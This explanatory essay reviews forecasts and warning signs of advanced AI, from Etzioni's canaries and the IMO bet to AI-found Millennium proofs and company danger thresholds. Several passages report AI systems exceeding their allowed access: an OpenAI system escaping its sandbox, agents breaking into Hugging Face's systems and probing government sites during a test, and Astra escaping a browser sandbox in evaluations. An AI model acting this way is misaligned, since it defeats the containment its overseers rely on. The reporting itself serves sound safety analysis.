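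A larger randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. Some could consult a language model, and the rest used whatever source they liked. When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than the comparison group, partly because they left out important details that a good doctor would have asked for. However, the models dated from 2024 and, unlike AMIE, were not designed to interview patients.

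Based on these results, AI working under supervision can match doctors at one important part of a consultation. None of the three studies tested an AI that examines patients, follows them for months and handles emergencies, which is closer to what Etzioni described.

| Etzioni's sign | Appeared by December 2026? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI that formulates its own learning problems | Partly, with people choosing the goals | Undecided |
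| Human-level self-driving cars | In some cities, but not generally | Undecided |
| AI doctors | For supervised interviews and diagnosis only | Undecided |
| Substantive conversation | Yes, in November 2022 | Informative about rapid progress; undecided about human-level AI |

The conversation sign was informative, because AI improved very quickly after it appeared. The absence of signs was much less reliable. Someone who heard Etzioni say in October 2020 that no canary had fallen, and concluded that AI was decades from mattering, would have seen ChatGPT released 25 months later. Driving and medical care are also poor candidates for early signs. Mistakes in them can kill people, so companies need years of evidence and legal permission before they can offer AI services widely in either field, however capable the AI is, whereas a laboratory can use an AI mathematician as soon as it works.

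Four years after ChatGPT, Etzioni's claim of "ample time" has not clearly failed. If human-level AI is still some way off, the first sign will have come more than four years ahead of it. If OpenAI's Greg Brockman was right to speak of an "AGI era" in September 2026, the sign came less than four years ahead. Either way, people have not finished the work Etzioni expected them to do in that time. In the summer of 2026, for example, an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment.

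Etzioni debated that incident with the physicist Max Tegmark, who worries much more about superintelligence. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether it was a case of rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. He had not become an alarmist. Earlier in the year, in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he called AI agents "still tools" and said that an agent might save ninety minutes on one request and produce garbage on an almost identical one. His car and doctor signs require more consistent performance than that.

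### Choosing signs from a map

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgement. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone adopted his idea and proposed a systematic way to choose canaries. They tried it on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful tasks.

The study's first step was to interview 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or other computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. The interviewers asked what deep learning, the method behind modern AI, could not do and perhaps never would, instead of asking for dates. These questions stay closer to what experts know, since a researcher who uses a method every day has seen it fail. Restating each limitation as an ability that AI still lacked gave 34 milestones, from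 grammar and common sense to conscious perception.

Cremer and Whittlestone then drew a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first should make progress on the second more likely. For example, an AI that can form abstract concepts may find it easier to reason about things it cannot observe, which may help it reason about causes. Finally, they looked for the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, because a breakthrough there should make many others more likely. The 2021 version, *Artificial Canaries*, added that a canary could also be a bottleneck, a single milestone that everything beyond it depends on.

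This addresses a weakness of the 2016 survey, which had no questions about how milestones depended on one another. But the method needs a group of experts to draw and debate the map, and in both papers Cremer and Whittlestone drew it themselves. They called the results preliminary and noted that experts in an earlier survey had considered many different relationships between milestones plausible. They also cautioned that a good map could help researchers build what it was meant to warn about.

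The 2020 map produced two canaries and the 2021 version added a third:

- Symbol-like representations: breaking what the AI perceives into separate, reusable parts, much as algebra uses *x*. This was supposed to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory: storing knowledge in a form that the AI can retrieve, reuse and update. This was supposed to unlock continual learning, analogies and long tasks with delayed rewards.
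- Positing unobservables: using ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

AI has mastered grammar and matched the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, so according to the map it should have symbol-like representations. Developers did not build these in, and researchers still disagree about how far neural networks form them during training. Either AI formed them without anyone noticing or it learned grammar and mathematics without them, and in both cases the canary gave no warning.

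Flexible memory is the clearest case of AI bypassing a canary. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet AI agents can work on long tasks by keeping notes in files and rereading them. This works for many purposes, although a model that rereads its notes has not learned a skill the way a person does. AI is still weak at continual learning, one of the abilities that flexible memory was meant to make possible. If human-level AI requires continual learning, this canary could still prove the most useful of the three.

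The milestone "positing unobservables" is too vague to score, and neither paper set a test or threshold. Language models discuss people's intentions fluently but can still miscount the objects in a picture. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested developing benchmarks for their canaries later. Without benchmarks, researchers can use the milestones to choose what to study, but governments cannot use them to decide when to act.

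### The public becomes worried without an alarm

Several published warning signs had appeared by late 2026, so Yudkowsky's prediction about how people would respond can be partly tested. Its central claim has held so far. ChatGPT did not produce general agreement that AGI was near, and in the 2023 survey AI researchers still gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2047. In September 2026, experts were still arguing about whether AGI had arrived.

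This test is not very demanding, because hardly any event produces the complete agreement Yudkowsky had in mind. Grace's account fits better on the more useful question of whether people can worry about AI without looking foolish. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. Anyone can learn from these polls what others privately believe, which a student in the smoky room had no way to do.

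Concern rose unevenly. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but by March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was asking in a podcast, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* The Quinnipiac result came six months later. Grace had seen concern rise and fall in similar waves during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Governments have moved more slowly than opinion. In August 2025, *The Problem*, an essay by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky, said the pace of AI had caught governments and voters "flat-footed". In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It had not become law by December. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that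 humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British law.

Yudkowsky had expected that institutions that ignored a distant danger would also mishandle a closer one. The lack of a binding ban is consistent with that, but it could also be because lawmakers judged the danger to be smaller than he does, or the drawbacks of a ban to be too great. He was right that no single sign would settle the argument, but too pessimistic about whether the public would take the danger seriously without one. It is still unclear whether governments will act in time.

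## Olympiad gold and the Millennium Prize Problems as signs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about how much warning the world will get before AI transforms it. Christiano expects several years of visibly faster growth first, and Yudkowsky doubts this. In November 2021 they looked for an earlier event on which their forecasts differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which high-school students have nine hours over two days to solve six difficult problems.

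Mathematics appealed to forecasters partly because experts can check a proof, so it leaves less to argue about than a chatbot that seems human. Many people also thought that hard problems required general reasoning. The Olympiad's problems are new every year, so nobody can memorise the answers. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* argued that once AI could beat people at mathematics, nothing else fundamental would be left, a claim much like one people had once made about chess.

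### 8% against 16%

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be capable of winning gold, under the contest's time limits, in at least one of the years 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. They took most of the conditions from the existing IMO Grand Challenge, but Yudkowsky did not want to require that the AI be open source. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and wrote a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

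Christiano and Yudkowsky bet what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money, meaning that the winner would give others a reason to trust his judgement more. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability Christiano had, so a gold would earn him a factor of two, or one bit of credit. Without a gold, Christiano would earn a factor of only 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. One reader thought a factor of two was far too generous, since neither man had put much work into the question.

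Christiano also wrote down in advance how much a gold would change his views on larger questions, which forecasters seldom do. One question was how likely a "hard takeoff" is, meaning a sudden jump to vastly more capable AI instead of a gradual climb. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that his figures imply.

| Christiano's belief | Before | After a gold | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
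| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | About 40% | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | About 50% | 2.3 |

He reasoned that a gold would show that progress depended on whether somebody made the engineering effort, not on slow, smooth improvement as models grew. The figures also imply that four years without a gold should have lowered his 25% only to about 24%, so the lack of one was little reassurance, even though a gold could be cause for alarm.

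Yudkowsky gave no such figures in his reply. He stressed that he had first named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Those events would be evidence of a gradual build-up, but none was likely to settle the disagreement by 2025.

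Christiano warned that the Olympiad was a poor test of his real disagreement with Yudkowsky, which was about whether progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields. He had never worked on theorem proving, the field had attracted little investment, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

### From silver to gold

In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six Olympiad problems and finished one point short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, far longer than a contestant gets. In July 2025 new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

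Christiano conceded, and a market on the prediction site Manifold resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. The two men had caused some confusion by giving the deadline as both the 2025 contest and the end of that year. Christiano explained in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest. The July results satisfied either reading.

Christiano did better on the hardest problem, which he gave AI a 4% chance of solving. Both companies' models failed on problem 6 in 2025. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, which only five contestants managed, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. His forecast therefore scored well, partly because of how he had defined the hardest problem.

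Christiano had also thought a gold might come from luck. In a year like 2015, when several problems suited mechanical methods, a collection of special-purpose solvers might have won gold without much general ability, as Deep Blue won at chess. The 2025 models were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, so their gold is better evidence of general reasoning than AlphaProof's silver.

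It is much harder to say whether this progress was sudden or gradual. AI's score rose from just below the gold threshold to exactly on it in a year, which looks gradual. But general language models had replaced specialised provers, and did in hours what had taken the provers days. After the market resolved, one reader of Christiano's post admitted to losing track of which theories the bet was meant to test.

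### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022, a larger group made forecasts about the same contest in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had assigned to what happened in AI. Those forecasts covered the Olympiad and three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

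| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad forecasts have Brier scores not far from 1, the worst possible:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

A single bad score may be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, although they are not independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them.

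The domain experts did better on AI, but they may have just expected faster change in whatever field they knew. They expected the cost of making hydrogen from renewable electricity to be $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions that had resolved, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

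The organisers wanted to learn whose views on human extinction deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, including risk from AI. The Olympiad result is therefore a reason to doubt the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI was improving, but it does not show that the more worried participants were right about the danger.

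### A 60% chance by 2040

The Millennium Prize Problems are a far harder test than the Olympiad. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

The most careful forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute surveys them roughly monthly, asks for their reasons, pays them and awards prizes for accuracy. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, made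 up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the experts took part in the survey that asked about the Millennium problems. It ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, a few weeks after the Olympiad golds, which some experts cited. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by the end of 2027, rising to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 30% or less for 2040 and another quarter giving 81% or more.

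Forecasters on Metaculus had answered several related questions by November 2025:

| Event | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Someone solves the next Millennium problem | September 2031 | 61 |
| AI solves the next one | 38% | 230 |
| Someone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | December 2059 | 21 |
| An AI working independently solves one, in a peer-reviewed journal | June 2035 | 20 |

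All four forecasts appear with isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

Experts who gave high probabilities often mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of the Millennium problems and expected to show it within a year or a year and a half. Experts who gave low probabilities pointed out that a contest problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One mathematician on the panel thought current AI could not do creative work of this kind at all. Another expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though another company did it first. A listener in 2025 would still have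 had good reason to trust the president more, since Hassabis had a product to promote.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The panel's forecast for 2027 will probably score well, even though AI solved two Millennium problems in 2026. The question uses the Clay Institute's rules, under which a solution must be published in a suitable outlet, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A solution published after 2025 therefore cannot count by the end of 2027. If AI only helped, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

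The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the delay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves "no", his 2% will score 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% will score 0.01, both close to a perfect 0. If the question counted the proofs when they appeared, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.81.

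Mayland gave a good answer to the question he was asked, but a government that wanted to know when AI would be able to solve such problems would have drawn the opposite of the right conclusion from his 2%. Strict resolution criteria avoid arguments like those over the 2016 survey's milestones, but here they add a delay of at least two years.

### Navier–Stokes in September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. The rules allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, with such a force, blow-up can happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians found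 the proof, using a model that was not publicly available. The run took 88 hours. The proof-checking language Lean confirmed the result.

The 88 hours do not include the years Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent developing a way to build forced blow-ups. Tao (2026) explained the method on the day of the announcement. It starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, fast-varying ripple in one place. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, and the next, finer ripple then grows on top of it. Repeating this without end produces the blow-up. The original version needed a rough outside force, which the prize rules do not allow.

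Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended the method to smooth forces, with a lot of help from AI. They released results for several related equations on the same day as OpenAI. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up this approach after hearing about their unpublished work. Live Science reported that month that OpenAI denies having seen the work. Whoever is right, people had found a promising approach to the problem before the 10,000 agents began.

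### Riemann in November

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis and a more general version of it, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

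Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis, about three months apart, give some idea of how much a human expert contributed. In the first, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and gave it little more than encouragement. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents check its approaches. It produced a new result about the zeros but did not prove the hypothesis. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from its methods to a proof.

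The second attempt took months of repeated work with an expert, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Comparing the two attempts suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered a lot, though Claude may also have improved between them. Maynard was not necessarily wrong, because he was judging the methods from the first attempt.

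Neither proof clearly meets the strictest Metaculus wording, which requires an AI "operating independently". Both fit the panel's looser wording much better, since it is hard to believe that either would have appeared in 2026 without AI.

### What easy checking explains

Buckmaster called the events of September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask in *After Math* (2026) whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess. If the comparison with Deep Blue is exact, the proofs are a false alarm, because a machine has again mastered one subject that people mistook for thinking in general.

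They probably show more than that. Unlike Deep Blue's victory, the mathematical work of 2025 and 2026 came largely from general language models. In its failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude chose lines of attack, abandoned hundreds of them and divided the checking among other agents, as researchers in every field do. The success also extended beyond two famous problems. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt.

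However, an AI can fail often in mathematics and still be useful, because a checker can discard its wrong proofs. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt and makes 10,000 independent attempts. It will produce about ten correct proofs, and a perfect checker such as Lean will almost certainly find at least one. If Lean is replaced by a good but imperfect judge, who accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, about 100 wrong answers will be accepted along with the ten correct ones. An accepted answer then has only a 9% chance of being correct, so nobody could rely on the results, even though the system is just as able as before.

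Most research is like the second case. A biologist with 10,000 plausible hypotheses cannot test them all in 88 hours. Easy checking also helps with training, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers. One expert on the LEAP panel gave this as a reason to expect fast progress in mathematics. It is also a reason to expect slower progress in fields where answers are harder to check.

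Even in mathematics, Lean checks only part of what people want from a proof. Torres describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not match its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written explanation is correct. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

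This matters because mathematicians value a problem partly for the ideas they develop while solving it. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the November results in order of how well people had "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last.

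One episode suggests that AI can judge more than what Lean can check. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. The draft was in ordinary prose, and a human expert had been reading it for months. But finding a mistake in an argument is easier than deciding which of 10,000 hypotheses to test by experiment.

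I find the optimistic argument convincing in a limited form, which is that AI can do original research over long periods when it can test its ideas quickly and cheaply. That goes well beyond what chess showed, but these proofs are weak evidence about fields where testing is slow. They also may not change much outside mathematics. Tao pointed out that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change weather forecasting or climate modeling, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can do.

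Olympiad gold was an informative sign of what AI would soon do in mathematics. It came about fourteen months before the Navier–Stokes proof, but few people used the warning. If the median expert's forecast probability rose steadily from 20% for 2030 to 60% for 2040, it would have reached 50% around 2038, thirteen years after the first gold. Subtracting two years for the Clay Institute's waiting period still leaves a gap of eleven years.

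It is still undecided whether gold was also a sign of transformative AI. Christiano's forecast runs until 2040, and although he expected a gold to be fairly significant evidence, it would have raised his probability only to about 40%. The Millennium proofs are undecided too, and they are harder to score because the panel and Metaculus asked when AI would solve such a problem but didn't say what a solution would mean.

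## Danger thresholds written by AI companies

The warning signs that AI companies publish come with a promised response, unlike the forecasts about the Millennium problems. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, tested new models for those abilities, and said what precautions they would take if they found one.

These thresholds are meant to identify dangerous AI, which isn't necessarily transformative. A model that helped amateurs make a biological weapon could lead to many deaths without changing how the economy works. But the companies also test for abilities that could make AI transformative, such as working for long periods without supervision and doing AI research.

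### What each company promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. One threshold for the third level, ASL-3, was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested models' biological knowledge to look for this ability and later supported a laboratory trial. If a model crossed the threshold, the company would block dangerous requests and make the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) harder to steal. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to say which safeguards models several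 generations away would need.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework that rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only the High and Critical levels. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.
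- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. It can then order "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or outside laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

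Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds it calls critical capability levels. One original level was the ability to let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks, such as those that disrupt national infrastructure. The company planned "early warning" tests that a model would fail before it reached the critical level, and intended to repeat them after every sixfold increase in its models' effective computing. A failed test would lead to a response plan. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise testing.

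### Crossed, or no longer ruled out

The table lists the main announcements up to September 2026. In most of them, the company did not say that a model had definitely crossed a threshold.

| Date | Company and area | Announcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, weapons | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out a crossing |
| By June 2025 | Google DeepMind, cyberattack | Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches an early-warning level | Below the critical level |
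| July 2025 | OpenAI, biology | ChatGPT agent treated as High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, cyberattack | First model treated as High | Treated as crossed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, autonomous AI research | Claude Opus 4.6 judged below the threshold | Not crossed, but harder to rule out |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, cyberattack | GPT-6 Astra may be Critical | Could not rule out a crossing |
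| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, cyberattack | GPT-6 Astra is Critical | Declared crossed |

Biology has been the hardest area to judge. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that can answer questions about viruses may not be able to guide an amateur through months of laboratory work. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

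The evidence was clearer in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system starting with only an ordinary user's permissions.

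Testers can check whether an attack on software works almost as easily as they can check a proof in Lean. Testing whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon is harder, because researchers would have to let amateurs try something similar. OpenAI still had to use judgement to decide whether Astra met its cybersecurity threshold. The threshold refers to flaws of every severity in *many* critical systems, and the company described only a few successful attacks in detail.

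The evidence on autonomy consists mostly of findings that models have not crossed the threshold, and the company itself doubts these findings. Anthropic (2026) said on its page of policy updates that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models without waiting for one to cross the threshold.

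### A 30% chance of a high rating

In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people forecast whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise that year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |
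| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The three forecasts with results have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters' skill, but their reasoning shows where they went wrong on weapons. Under the 2023 rules, a model could earn a "high" rating either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of weapons threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating any weapons threat. Many forecasters argued that models couldn't enable truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models could give amateurs meaningful help, which Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 had done by the end of the year.

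Some forecasters may also have expected OpenAI to under-report the risk. The question was about what the company would announce as well as what its models could do. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, so a forecaster could have judged the model's ability correctly and still answered the question wrong.

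Another problem with forecasting a company's own ratings is that the company can drop a category before the forecast is checked. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, so nobody could learn whether 40% was a good forecast for that question.

### Changing the rules near the threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and set five criteria for the abilities it would track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through rules on political campaigning and lobbying and through investigations of misuse. It also dropped the low and medium levels,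 which it said had played no part in its decisions.

Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy at Brookings and other institutes, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading persuasion "ignores context", and called OpenAI's framework an example of the industry's hubris. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

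The same revision allowed OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly announce that it was changing its safeguards, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic changed its rules more often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes were corrections based on experience. In 2024, for example, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Other changes came suspiciously close to when the rule would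 matter. In May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided, in what it called a minor revision, that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

The largest change to Anthropic's policy came on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the company reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for AI research. The earlier policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic instead set out the precautions it would take whatever its rivals did, and separately recommended stricter ones for the whole industry. It also promised to publish non-binding safety goals and grade itself on them, and to report on its models' risks every three to six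 months, with outside experts reviewing the reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave three reasons: test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company could not meet the higher levels alone. On the last point, a RAND report had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

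Critics objected that Anthropic had presented its original promise without an exception for competition. Rivals were already building powerful models in 2023, so their existence was no surprise. Defenders replied that the company had always meant such commitments partly as a model for regulation. Admitting that a promise is impossible before the time comes to keep it has some merit. But a commitment to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as it had been before it wrote any policy.

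### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI did stop some of its work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack software. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and later restored them one by one under stricter controls.

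On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a different model from the one in the incident. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stronger security requirements. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

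OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and the early results for Astra, but the order of events suggests that the break-in mattered more. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, Associated Press, 2026) dates the first halt to July, before OpenAI had the Astra results, which it said on 7 August were from the past few days. If the July date is right, the threshold may have prolonged the halt but cannot have started it.

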